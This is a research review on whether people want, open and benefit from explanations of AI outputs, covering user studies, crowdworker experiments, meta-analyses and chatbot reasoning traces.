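In *Assessing Demand for Transparency in Intelligent Systems Using Machine Learning*, a study from the late 2010s, Vorm asked graduate students to imagine using five AI systems. One assessed job candidates, and the others recommended investments, chose adverts on a social network, recommended cancer treatments, and suggested films and restaurants. For each system, the students had to decide whether to follow its output, and they wrote down any questions whose answers would help them decide. They then sorted their questions into seven groups: the data behind the output, its uncertainty, the system's logic, its past reliability, its confidence, how well it knew the user, and what other people had done with similar recommendations.

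Overall, the students cared most about data, logic and confidence, but they expected these priorities to change with the situation. For the riskiest decisions, such as cancer treatment, they most wanted to know about uncertainty and confidence. They thought a patient would mainly want to know how reliable the system was and whether it had used the patient's own data. They argued a lot about these roles, and Vorm saw little agreement.

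The exercise shows which questions people can think of, but not which ones they would interrupt their work to ask. Vorm had told the students to write questions, the systems didn't exist, and nobody had to spend time reading the answers. Surveys have the same weakness. Drzyzga (2026), in *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reports a survey first presented in 2023, in which 179 students rated six kinds of explanation a recommendation system might give. The median rating was 4 or 5 out of 5 for all six. But five of the six items about controlling the system also had a median of 4, so the ratings hardly distinguish explanations from other nice-to-have features.

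People who would have to use a real model at work also say they want reasons. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 child-welfare screeners in Colorado, who decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. Their county was introducing a model that scores each case from 1 to 20 according to how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. The screeners were confident they would want to know why the model gave a score, and they also wanted to know what steps it took. Some wanted to see similar past cases, but others thought they wouldn't have time to digest them.

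The researchers then built several displays, and 13 of the screeners tried them on realistic cases with artificial data. The screeners called a list of the factors behind the individual score helpful in 92% of their case analyses. One display described the logic of the model as a whole and gave its performance figures, but they never called it helpful. Another display showed how often the authorities had removed children with a given score from home, and the screeners called it helpful in 21% of analyses.

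This is some evidence that users need more than a track record, but the comparison was not quite fair. The list of factors opened by default, and it matched the screeners' practice of weighing factors that raise and lower the risk. The screeners also said the general displays might be useful in training. That would make sense, since facts about the whole model are the same for every case and people need to learn them only once.

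When researchers ask an open question, fewer people bring up explanations. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), people solved puzzles by sliding cars around a grid to let a red car out. For 44 of the players, an AI could make some of the moves. The researchers then asked these players what they had disliked and what the AI should do differently. The researchers counted five players who raised the need for explanations, though the paper quotes seven, including one who wanted "commentary with its moves".

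Several players wanted the AI to move faster, which is understandable because players started each puzzle with $3 and lost a cent every second, plus five cents for every move the AI made. Reading an explanation for ten seconds would have cost as much as two more moves.

### What people do when information takes effort

*Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) found that users who were curious about an AI system would not always make much effort to learn about it. The researchers interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photos and recordings, starting with a survey based on the list of questions that Liao and colleagues developed at IBM. For every question, most or all of the users said they already had a good idea of the answer or were curious to know more. When asked how much effort they would make to find out, half said they wouldn't go far out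 of their way, though some would read documentation if it was easy to find. The main exceptions were people who worked with AI and people with an unusually strong interest in birds. One user preferred not to know, so as not to "ruin the mystique".

All 20 users wanted information that would help them use the app. Eight wanted it to show its confidence. Another wanted it to mark when each bird sings in a recording, because it is hard to match songs to species when several birds sing at once. Five had already run their own tests, for example by imitating birds or removing the location from a recording to see whether the answer changed. These tests are better evidence of demand than the survey answers, because people had spent their own time on them. They also suggest the users cared more about where the app fails and how to check it than about how it works.

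Demand is even lower when people report it day by day. Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, studied low-cost software in everyday use that adapts to its users. The 21 people they interviewed tended to think that viewing an explanation wasn't worth the effort, and could sometimes understand the software without one. Another 14 people kept a diary for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries. The diaries recorded what people wanted, and they might have opened an explanation even less often.

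Chatbot users can ask for an explanation just by typing a question. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 participants, recruited from a London university, use Microsoft's Copilot to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. None of them asked Copilot how it had produced an answer. They trusted answers with citations more, but usually didn't open the links. One participant, who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, opened a link and found a site about talking to people in distress. The participant still thought the answer sounded logical, but began to wonder whether it was true.

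A citation lets the user check the answer but doesn't explain the model. Still, clicks on citations are among the few signs of demand that researchers can measure on a large scale. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing data shared by 900 American adults, including 12,593 searches that produced an AI summary. The Reuters Institute has asked about similar behaviour in surveys, including its *Generative AI and news report 2025* and a 2026 survey covered in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) cites research for an association of publishers, who have a financial interest because they lose visitors when people don't click.

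| Source | People and date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults, March 2025 | Browsing data | People clicked a link in the AI summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one |
| Reuters Institute | People in six countries who had seen AI search answers, mid-2025 | Survey | 33% said they always or often click the links, and 28% said rarely or never |
| The Decoder | All respondents in 27 markets, 2026 | Survey | 4% said they always or often click from chatbots to original sources |
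| Reeves | ChatGPT users in the UK, 2026 | Survey | One in four said they click through to links |

The 4% is a share of all respondents, including people who don't use chatbots, so it doesn't contradict the higher figures. The first two rows are harder to reconcile, although the Reuters Institute describes its answers as broadly in line with web tracking. If the 33% who said "always" or "often" clicked in only one search out of ten, and nobody else ever clicked, people would click on 3.3% of visits, assuming everyone searched equally often. That is more than three times the share in the browsing data.

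Differences in method explain some of this gap. Pew Research Center counted only the first three links in each summary and collected the summaries a few weeks after the searches. The survey also covered other countries. Even so, people probably overstate how often they check. They didn't compensate by opening the ordinary search results, which they clicked on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Some of that difference may arise because searches that produce summaries tend to be longer and are more often phrased as questions.

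Showing an explanation automatically saves users a click, but reading it still takes time. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues tested this in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) with 12 ward managers or assistant managers and four nurses, who wore eye-tracking glasses while they judged suggested changes to a month's shift plan. Each participant saw one set of six suggestions with short reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and one set without. With reasons, the typical share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%.

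When the suggestions came with reasons, participants looked at the suggestions for 14 seconds longer on average and at the plan for 20 seconds less. Their total viewing time stayed at about 162 seconds, so they read the reasons largely in time they would have spent looking at the plan. They accepted about the same number of suggestions, 4.50 out of six with reasons and 4.44 without, and were about equally confident in their decisions. With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect.

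Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced the need to check the plan by eye. But participants may also have checked less than they should have, and eye tracking can't distinguish these possibilities.

The same participants saw forecasts of staffing needs, each with a shaded band showing its uncertainty. The band was similar to the confidence display that many Merlin users wanted, but participants often misread it, even though they could open a note explaining it. Their confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Designers therefore still have to check that users can understand the information they ask for.

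### What makes people want an explanation

Surprise is the best-supported reason users ask for explanations. *The use of explanations in knowledge-based systems* (Mao and Benbasat, 2000) recorded people's thoughts as they used an expert system for financial analysis. They requested explanations when something in the output seemed odd and they had trouble understanding it. Novices and experienced professionals differed in how much they used explanations and what they used them for.

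Correct outputs can still surprise people. In the puzzle study, the AI was a conventional search program that always took the shortest route to a solution, but some players found its moves random or pointless. One suspected it of choosing bad moves on purpose. *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* (2022) describes experiments in which people's expectations affected which explanation they preferred and whether they needed one.

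Disagreement can have the same effect, but only if the user thinks the model might be right. When the child-welfare screeners practised with the model on past cases, one team saw an unexpectedly high score and looked at the family's history again. Another team was surprised by a low score but didn't reconsider its decision. This fits Dhaliwal's finding that people opened the fewest explanations when they agreed or disagreed most strongly.

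High stakes probably increase demand for explanations too, but most of the evidence is self-reported. Vorm's students said they would want different information for riskier decisions, many people in the Reuters Institute survey said they check AI answers about health or politics, and the Copilot users said they would check anything with real consequences. None of these studies recorded whether people did what they said.

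Some people want explanations because they hope to learn from them. Kim and colleagues showed mock-ups of explanations to 20 users of Merlin, a bird identification app. Fourteen said they would use the explanations to get better at identifying birds, and only seven said they would use them to decide when to trust the app. Kim and colleagues suspect that users want to learn from Merlin because it identifies birds better than most of them can, and that people may not want to learn from products that do what they can already do themselves.

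Lack of time limits how far users can act on any of these motives. The child-welfare teams spent five to ten minutes on each case, mostly going over its details, and then discussed the decision for one or two minutes. The first version of the screen listed all of the model's 400-plus factors, many of which barely affected the score. One participant asked to see only the ones that mattered, and the researchers cut the default list to ten. The screeners still wanted reasons, but in a form they could read during the discussion.

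### How much of the gap comes from the studies

Part of the gap between what people say and what they do comes from how researchers ask. A list of possible explanations includes things people would never have thought of, and agreeing that an item is important takes little effort. One Merlin user said that questions about how the app judged a particular bird would never have occurred to them. In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, multiple-choice answers also differed from free-text answers, especially when the system's output was not what people expected.

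Differences in setting also widen the gap between stated and observed demand. Many of the people who said they wanted explanations were thinking about child abuse or cancer, while low demand was observed mostly in everyday software and web searches. A screener might open explanations far more often than someone looking up a recipe. None of these studies recorded how often people open explanations while making real decisions with serious consequences.

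The Merlin interviews avoid this problem because the same people answered both sets of questions about the same app. Participants' interest fell when the researchers mentioned effort, as the cost-benefit model of checking predicts. So the gap is probably real, but its size in a hospital or a child-welfare office is unknown. The Merlin users were also only estimating how much effort they would make.

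Low use doesn't always mean low demand, because people can't open an explanation that the product doesn't offer, and they may stop looking if the first few are useless. Clicks are also hard to interpret. In the Reuters Institute survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. People who trust the answers may click to read more about the subject, or they may trust the answers because they have checked some of them.

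To settle whether users want explanations and use them, researchers would need records from a product that people use for serious work. A hospital could place an explanation one click away from each risk score and log when physicians open it, how long they keep it open, and how many patients are waiting. On a random sample of cases, physicians would enter their own estimate before seeing the score, so that researchers could measure how much the two differ. On other random samples, the explanation would appear automatically or take several clicks to reach, which would show how much effort affects use. The hospital could also occasionally ask physicians whether they had wanted information that the screen didn't offer. The study would have to run for months, because people may open a new feature out of curiosity and then stop.

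The hospital would also have to find out later which scores were wrong, because the overall rate of use doesn't show whether physicians open explanations for those scores. If physicians used the model from the earlier example, which makes 57 errors in 1,000 cases, and opened the explanation in 7% of cases, as in the diary study, they would open 70 explanations. Those 70 would cover about four of the errors if the physicians' choice of cases had nothing to do with the errors, but could cover all 57 if they opened explanations whenever the model was wrong.

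## Whether explanations improve users' decisions

A physician who opens the explanation for a wrong score still has to recognise that the score is wrong. To test whether explanations help people do this, researchers usually show participants the explanation automatically and count how many of their final decisions are right.

### Person, model and team

To tell whether explanations improve decisions, researchers need to compare the accuracy of people working alone, of the model alone, of people who see the model's output, and of people who also see an explanation. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) shows why these comparisons are needed, using an experiment in which people did different tasks with the same screen layout and an equally accurate model.

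| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people did 14 percentage points better with the model than without it, but they would have gained 18 points by accepting every answer it gave.

Suppose people are right in a share h of cases when they work alone, and the model is right in a share a. If they follow the model in a random share s of cases and use their own judgement in the rest, their accuracy is

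T = sa + (1 − s)h.

If a person follows the model on a random share of cases, the resulting accuracy will on average lie between the person's accuracy alone and the model's. So when the model is better than the person, following it some of the time raises accuracy, even if the person has no idea when it is wrong. Following the model on a random 78% of the hotel reviews would have produced the observed 69%. Random following can't explain the 90% accuracy on birds, which is higher than both of the separate accuracies, 81% and 73%, so people must have had some sense of when to follow the model.

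Explanations raise the same problem. In a task with two possible answers, let r be the share of the model's right answers that people accept, and w the share of its wrong answers that they accept. Then

T = ar + (1 − a)(1 − w).

If an explanation makes people accept 10 percentage points more of both the model's right outputs and its wrong ones, the accuracy of their decisions (T) changes by 0.1 × (2a − 1), where a is the model's accuracy. For a model that is right 87% of the time, persuasion alone raises T by 7.4 percentage points. To show that explanations help people judge a model's output, researchers have to show that the share of wrong outputs people accept (w) falls without a similar fall in the share of right outputs they accept (r).

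Where the law or ethics requires a person to decide, helping that person do better than they would alone is still useful. But if the model alone does best, a hospital could get the same improvement by telling its staff to follow the model more often.

### Fake reviews and persuasive highlights

An early experiment illustrates how far people can be persuaded. For *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) hired people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, to tell genuine TripAdvisor hotel reviews from fakes written by other Mechanical Turk workers. A simple model that adds up weights for the words in a review classified 87% of the 320 test reviews correctly. Each version of the task had 80 workers, who each judged 20 reviews for 5 cents a review plus a 40% bonus for correct answers.

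| What workers saw besides the review | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's answer | 61.9% |
| The answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The answer, with the ten most heavily weighted words shaded | 72.5% |
| The answer and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Shading the words raised accuracy by more than 10 points over the answer alone. But workers who saw the shading followed the model on 78.7% of the reviews. Someone who followed it on a random 78.7% and contradicted it on the others would have been right on

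0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71.2%,

which is almost as good as the 72.5% that the workers achieved. The published figures imply that they accepted about 79% of the model's right answers and 74% of its wrong ones. So the explanation improved their accuracy mainly by making them more compliant. Even shading random words made workers follow the model more often than they did when they saw only its answer, though the real shading had a larger effect.

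The statement of accuracy had a similar effect. Lai and Tan falsely told some workers that the model was only 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss. These workers still followed it more than workers who had no accuracy figure. The effect disappeared when the statement added that the model was right 5 times out of 10. Giving users only a percentage can therefore persuade them as indiscriminately as shaded words can, though wording it as a count may help.

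### When people and the model are equally good

In the hotel experiment, the model was so much better than the workers that they could hardly have improved on it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues found the same imbalance in a series of earlier studies that seemed to show that explanations helped (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020). In one, people guessed whether someone had a high income. They were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 75% of the time.

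Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Some participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 Amazon book reviews as positive or negative, and others answered 20 questions from the entrance exam for American law schools. The model was right on 84% of each set of reviews and 65% of the exam questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk and ended up with about 100 for each version of each task. They paid a bonus for every right answer and, for the reviews, a further bonus for scores above 90%, which nobody could reach by always following the model.

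Some participants saw the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was a set of highlighted words or phrases that supported the answer. For exam questions, it was a short argument that one of the researchers wrote based on a textbook. Some explanations also included support for the second most likely answer, either every time or only when the model's confidence was low.

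On all three tasks, people working with the model did better than either people or the model alone. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, people who saw the model's answer and confidence scored 89%, and people who also saw highlights supporting the answer scored 88%. No form of explanation significantly improved on showing just the answer and confidence in any task. On beer reviews and exam questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

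On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation made people more accurate when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this happened because most of the model's mistakes there were easy to spot. Participants may have become more careful after catching a few obvious ones. They also learned after every review whether they were right, which a physician seldom does.

Explanations had little to add to the confidence figure. In each set of reviews, the model made eight mistakes, seven of them among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. Participants who checked those 25 more carefully were therefore already checking most of the mistakes. Explaining both possible answers when the model was unsure made participants agree with it less on those reviews. They still had to work out the right answer themselves, though, and their final answers were not significantly more accurate.

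### A transparent model and an impossible apartment

A highlighted phrase is only a partial account of what a model did. The experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) gave people the whole model. The four experiments had 3,800 participants from Mechanical Turk, who estimated what apartments in New York had sold for. Everyone who had a model saw the same apartments and almost identical predictions. The model used either two facts about an apartment or eight, and participants either saw its formula or didn't. The shorter formula was

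price = constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet.

People who saw this formula were the best at predicting the model's output, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments they followed their model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's output followed theirs. Following it more closely would have helped them, since the model was more accurate than they were. In the first two experiments, among the people who had a model, those who saw the eight-fact formula did worst on ordinary apartments.

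The researchers also included apartments on which the model was badly wrong. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which few buyers would pay. People who saw the formula could have worked this out, yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't see it. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, produced the same result. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had no model made the best estimates.

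Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people who were busy with the formula overlooked the apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned there was a model, and seeing the formula no longer made a detectable difference. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning moved estimates further from the model's mistaken price, and among people who received it, those who saw the formula did about as well as those who didn't. Without the warning, people who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the mistake.

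These are some of the largest experiments on the subject, and they isolate the effect of transparency well because nothing else differed. However, they involved only one kind of model and one neighbourhood. Most of the evidence on large mistakes comes from apartments with far too many bathrooms, and people might react differently to other kinds of mistakes.

### Making people think first

If people don't think about an explanation, a designer could make them do so. Buçinca and colleagues took this idea from medicine, where checklists and deliberate pauses have improved diagnoses. In their experiment, 199 Mechanical Turk participants looked at photos of meals and swapped the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, showing how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar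 it would taste. In a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so it suggested replacing something else.

Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a note of the AI's confidence. Others had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or choose their own answer before seeing them.

| Result | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Made to think first |
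|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Making people think first reduced overreliance by a quarter, but it didn't improve their overall results because they did worse when the AI was right. The figures imply that, for meals the AI got right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time when made to think first, compared with 72% when the explanation appeared at once. The AI alone would have found it in 75% of all meals. When the AI was wrong, people did far better without it than with any version of it, even though they could have spotted its mistakes by noticing, for example, that the rice in the photo was missing from its list.

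Participants tended to like and trust a design less when they did better with it on the meals the AI got wrong, though the average difference in ratings was small. They rated the designs that made them think as significantly more complex. They also rated these designs lower for trust and preference, but those differences could have been due to chance. People who said they enjoy hard thinking benefited most, so in a hospital the designs might help the most careful staff more than the others.

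The experiment shows that forcing people to think changes how they use an AI with explanations. But every participant who had the AI's help could also see its explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations were better than none.

### What the pooled studies show

Single experiments depend on the choice of task, so it helps to combine many. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 74 papers from January 2020 to June 2023, with 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. Because the experiments measured performance in different ways, the review expresses each difference in standard deviations,

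g ≈ (average score with the AI − average score in the comparison) / standard deviation,

with a small correction for experiments with few participants.

People with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an AI did better than about 74% of people without one. But the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When the AI was better than the person, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. When the person was better, the combination did better than the person alone by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

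Neither giving an explanation nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments described above, because studies with explanations also differed from those without in their tasks and models. If explanations help in some settings and harm in others, the average would hide both effects.

The same researchers published a successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in October 2026. It covers only generative AI, such as chatbots. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the numbers, while people checked samples. The new review includes 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review.

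| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| With the AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| With the AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The overall pattern has therefore stayed the same even though models have become much more capable. The lower row is less certain for 2026 because only 171 of the comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

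The new review has one result in favour of explanations, which is that people improved more over working alone when the AI explained its output. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for further research because they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and because studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. The gain is also measured against people working alone, so explanations could have produced it by persuading people to follow the AI.

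*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (May 2026) suggests that explanations can persuade people without improving their decisions. Explanations written by a language model did not meaningfully improve people's accuracy or make their confidence better founded. They led people to rely more on the AI's predictions, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. Persuasive explanations also made people slower to decide. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) shows a prediction and its explanation in stages to separate their effects, and concludes that different tasks need different kinds of support.

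### Where fuller explanations help

The evidence for explanations is better when people need to understand a system in order to change what it does. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper. The explanations varied in how accurately they described the system's reasoning and how much of it they covered. After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the system had chosen it, and the team scored each participant's understanding from 0 to 10.

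In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, three of the four highest scores came from the group that received the fullest and most truthful explanations, which the researchers had expected to overwhelm people. That group mostly trusted its explanations. People who received a complete but oversimplified account trusted theirs least, and one of them couldn't understand why the system kept mentioning only loudness.

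With about four people in each group, this is weak evidence about the size of the effect. The participants also had up to two hours and a researcher asking them questions, which would have focused their attention. Even so, they all assumed at some point that the system used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. The study also measured people's understanding, not their decisions, and the apartment experiments show that better understanding doesn't guarantee better decisions.

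People may also feel they understand a system better without being able to predict it better. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) reports an experiment with 200 people in which explanations changed how predictable a program for classifying reviews seemed, but not how often people correctly predicted its answers.

Understanding is more clearly useful when people can act on it by correcting the model. Kulesza and others later built EluciDebug, a program that sorts messages by topic and shows which words it relied on. Users could tell it that a message was in the wrong category or that a word should count for more. According to *No Explainability without Accountability* by Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, EluciDebug's users understood the program and corrected its mistakes better than users of a version without explanations or control over words. The comparison doesn't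 separate the effects of the two features, but they plausibly depend on each other, since users can't correct the weight of a word if they don't know the program uses it.

In 2020, Smith-Renner and colleagues varied explanations and feedback independently in two experiments with 180 people each. Participants reviewed a model's sorting of emails into hockey and baseball. When the model was right only about three-quarters of the time, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while being able to give feedback had the opposite effect. Explanations with no way to respond to them were the worst combination. The model never used the feedback, so the experiments measured how people felt, not whether their corrections worked.

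A physician usually can't correct the model behind a risk score during a consultation. But a hospital could let physicians tell the people who maintain the model when an explanation gives a bad reason. The explanation would then be useful even if it didn't improve the decision about the current patient.

### Paid strangers and professionals

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were doing short tasks for small payments, and there are good reasons to doubt that professionals would behave the same way. Lai and Tan's workers were no better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they knew little that would help them judge an explanation. A physician knows enough to object to something like the asthma rule. Physicians are also accountable for their mistakes, whereas Lai and Tan's workers lost only two cents for each hotel review they misjudged.

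In other ways the experiments made things easier than a hospital would. The explanation was already on the screen, no patients were waiting, and participants in some experiments learned the right answer after each case. The models in the experiments on reviews, exam questions and meals were wrong in 13% to 35% of cases, which gave participants more reason to stay alert than a physician has when a program is wrong once in a hundred cases. Even experienced doctors jump to conclusions, which is why the medical checklists that inspired Buçinca and colleagues exist.

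The pooled studies give only indirect evidence. In the 2024 review, which included doctors and students as well as crowdworkers, the type of participant made no significant difference. In the 2026 review, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did. This suggests that experiments with crowdworkers may understate how much professionals gain from AI, but the finding is about the AI's help as a whole, not how much explanations contribute.

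The numbers from these experiments therefore can't be applied to a clinic. But designers have often assumed that an explanation will make users more discerning, and in these experiments explanations repeatedly failed to do so even though conditions were in some ways favourable, so anyone who expects physicians to do better should have to show it in tests with physicians.

### Catching the model's faults

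The safety argument for explanations depends on users noticing when a model is wrong in a way that testing missed, even if average accuracy doesn't improve. The apartment with three bathrooms comes closest to the asthma rule, because the formula displayed a bad reason that an ordinary person could recognise. Yet users who saw the formula were worse at correcting the price. The researchers had used the same formula to see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the apartment to exploit this. Transparency helped the people who were looking for a weakness and had time to look, as it did in the pneumonia project.

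Explanations can help users catch mistakes that are plain from the explanation itself, as in the maze studies, but few explanations in medicine make mistakes that easy to see. For other tasks, the experiments suggest two simpler aids, a confidence figure and a warning that a case is unusual. Neither would have exposed the asthma rule, because patients with asthma weren't unusual and their low scores were accurate under usual care.

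Asking physicians for their own judgement first is more likely to work. A physician who had already rated a patient with asthma as high-risk would be surprised by a low score, and so more likely to look for the reason. In the meal experiment, this order was one of the three designs that together reduced overreliance. But physicians would have to assess every patient unaided, including the many whose scores are right, and some would reject good scores. None of these experiments tested this order with physicians and a fault that only medical knowledge could expose.

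## What the reasoning shown by chatbots is worth to users

Most of the explanations in those experiments were highlights, formulas or short notes. Chatbots can show users much more, because many of the language models behind them write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences. Users can read this text without technical training, so it might help them where other explanations have mostly failed.

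A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or beside its answer, in which it may restate the problem, try an approach and correct a mistake. Developers introduced traces to make answers more accurate and only later began to present them as explanations, as Lim, Shin and Hong point out in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026). A model writes piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it, so a trace that comes first helps to produce the answer, unlike a highlight that a second program adds afterwards. But the numbers inside the network determine each word, and the trace may leave out some of what influenced the answer.

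Products differ in how much of this they display.

| What the user sees | What it contains | Where users find it |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Everything the model wrote before its answer | Open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download and run |
| Summary of the trace | A shorter account of the steps | ChatGPT, in a panel that the user can open, and several other commercial systems |
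| Explanation in the answer | Facts or steps that support the answer | Most chatbots, by default |
| Source links | Web pages on the same subject | Perplexity, Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini, though not with every answer |
| The answer alone | A word, a number or a sentence | Rare, unless the user asks for it |

The first two rows follow the descriptions of these displays in *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, May 2026). The third row is easy to confuse with them. An explanation in the answer gives reasons to believe the answer, whereas a trace appears to record how the model reached it.

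### Whether reading the trace helps

Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 people in the United States ten logic problems like those on the entrance exam for American law schools. Everyone had to consult a chatbot on each problem. One group saw only its answers, another saw its full reasoning trace and could then click to reveal the answer, and a third saw a summary of the trace with the answer. Afterwards, participants estimated how many problems they had solved.

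| What participants saw | Problems solved, out of 10 | Their own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 |
| The full trace, then the answer on request | 5.46 | 7.91 |
| A summary and the answer | 6.11 | 8.07 |

People who saw full traces solved the fewest problems but thought they had done as well as everyone else. The traces may not be the cause, however, because they came from a different model. GPT-5 wrote the summaries and the bare answers but doesn't reveal its full traces, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b for those. They chose problems that each model got right five times out of ten, but one model's text may still have been harder to follow. Having to click for the answer may also have affected the results.

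The comparison between summaries and bare answers is fairer because GPT-5 produced both. Summaries made no detectable difference to people's scores, but they raised trust in the AI from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale, and people found the chatbot more interesting to use.

No display helped people judge their own work. In all three groups, participants' estimates of their scores were almost unrelated to their actual scores, with correlations of about 0.1. Those who enjoyed the chatbot more also overestimated their scores more. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that when text reads smoothly, people mistake that for their own understanding, though the correlation between enjoyment and overestimation can't establish this.

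Participants' comments show that they used the same text in different ways. About 35% of those shown full reasoning traces mostly accepted the chatbot's answers, compared with 28% of those shown summaries. Another 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group worked out their own answer first and then used the reasoning to check it. A tenth of the full-trace group found the text a burden, and one participant asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

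People may do better when asked to find a mistake in the trace. Lim and colleagues recruited 50 people in university classes and had them inspect traces that GPT-5 had written in six formats. The researchers had inserted one error into some of the traces. When the trace was a plain series of steps, participants located the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in 7.7% of the correct traces. When the trace was a plan followed by its execution, those rates were 57.1% and 19.2%.

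Participants still preferred the format with a plan overall, by 26% to 22%. They most often chose the format that splits a problem into smaller ones as best for critical evaluation, but it led to the most false alarms, 20.8%. Each participant judged each format on only one problem in this part of the study, so a few people account for the differences in false alarms. The study shows that people can find a planted error in a short trace when asked to look for one, but not whether they would look without being asked or whether a trace helps them decide to reject an answer.

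Designers can make reasoning traces easier to inspect. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had models divide their traces into steps that each state a goal, the assumptions and a result. Users can click on a step to highlight the earlier ones it relies on. If they correct a mistake in a step, the model keeps the earlier steps and continues from the corrected one. People rated this format as more useful and easier to use than an ordinary trace. These ratings are weak evidence, because preference had little to do with performance in the other studies, but being able to correct a step gives users a reason to read it.

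### When the reasoning is wrong or sounds sure

Both a flaw in the reasoning and a change of tone make people less likely to accept a chatbot's answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people ask a mock chatbot six factual questions and accept or reject its answers. The researchers planted a flaw in half of the rationales. They also ended some rationales with a sentence expressing certainty and others with one expressing doubt, whether or not the rationale was sound.

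People accepted 94% of answers with a sound rationale and 86% of those with a flawed one. They accepted 96% when the rationale ended with a statement of certainty, 91% when it had no such statement, and 84% when it ended with doubt. The closing statement carried no information about the quality of the reasoning, yet it affected people at least as much as an actual mistake did.

Noticing a mistake in the reasoning doesn't always lead to a better decision either, because the user may then reject a correct answer. In one of the study's examples, the chatbot correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but its rationale first places Miami in California before correctly placing it on the Atlantic.

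Sun and colleagues also varied whether the rationale appeared with the answer, after a delay or when the user clicked a button. They found no significant effect, although with only 22 or 23 people in each group they could have missed a real one. Every group had access to a rationale, so the study didn't test whether having one is better than having none.

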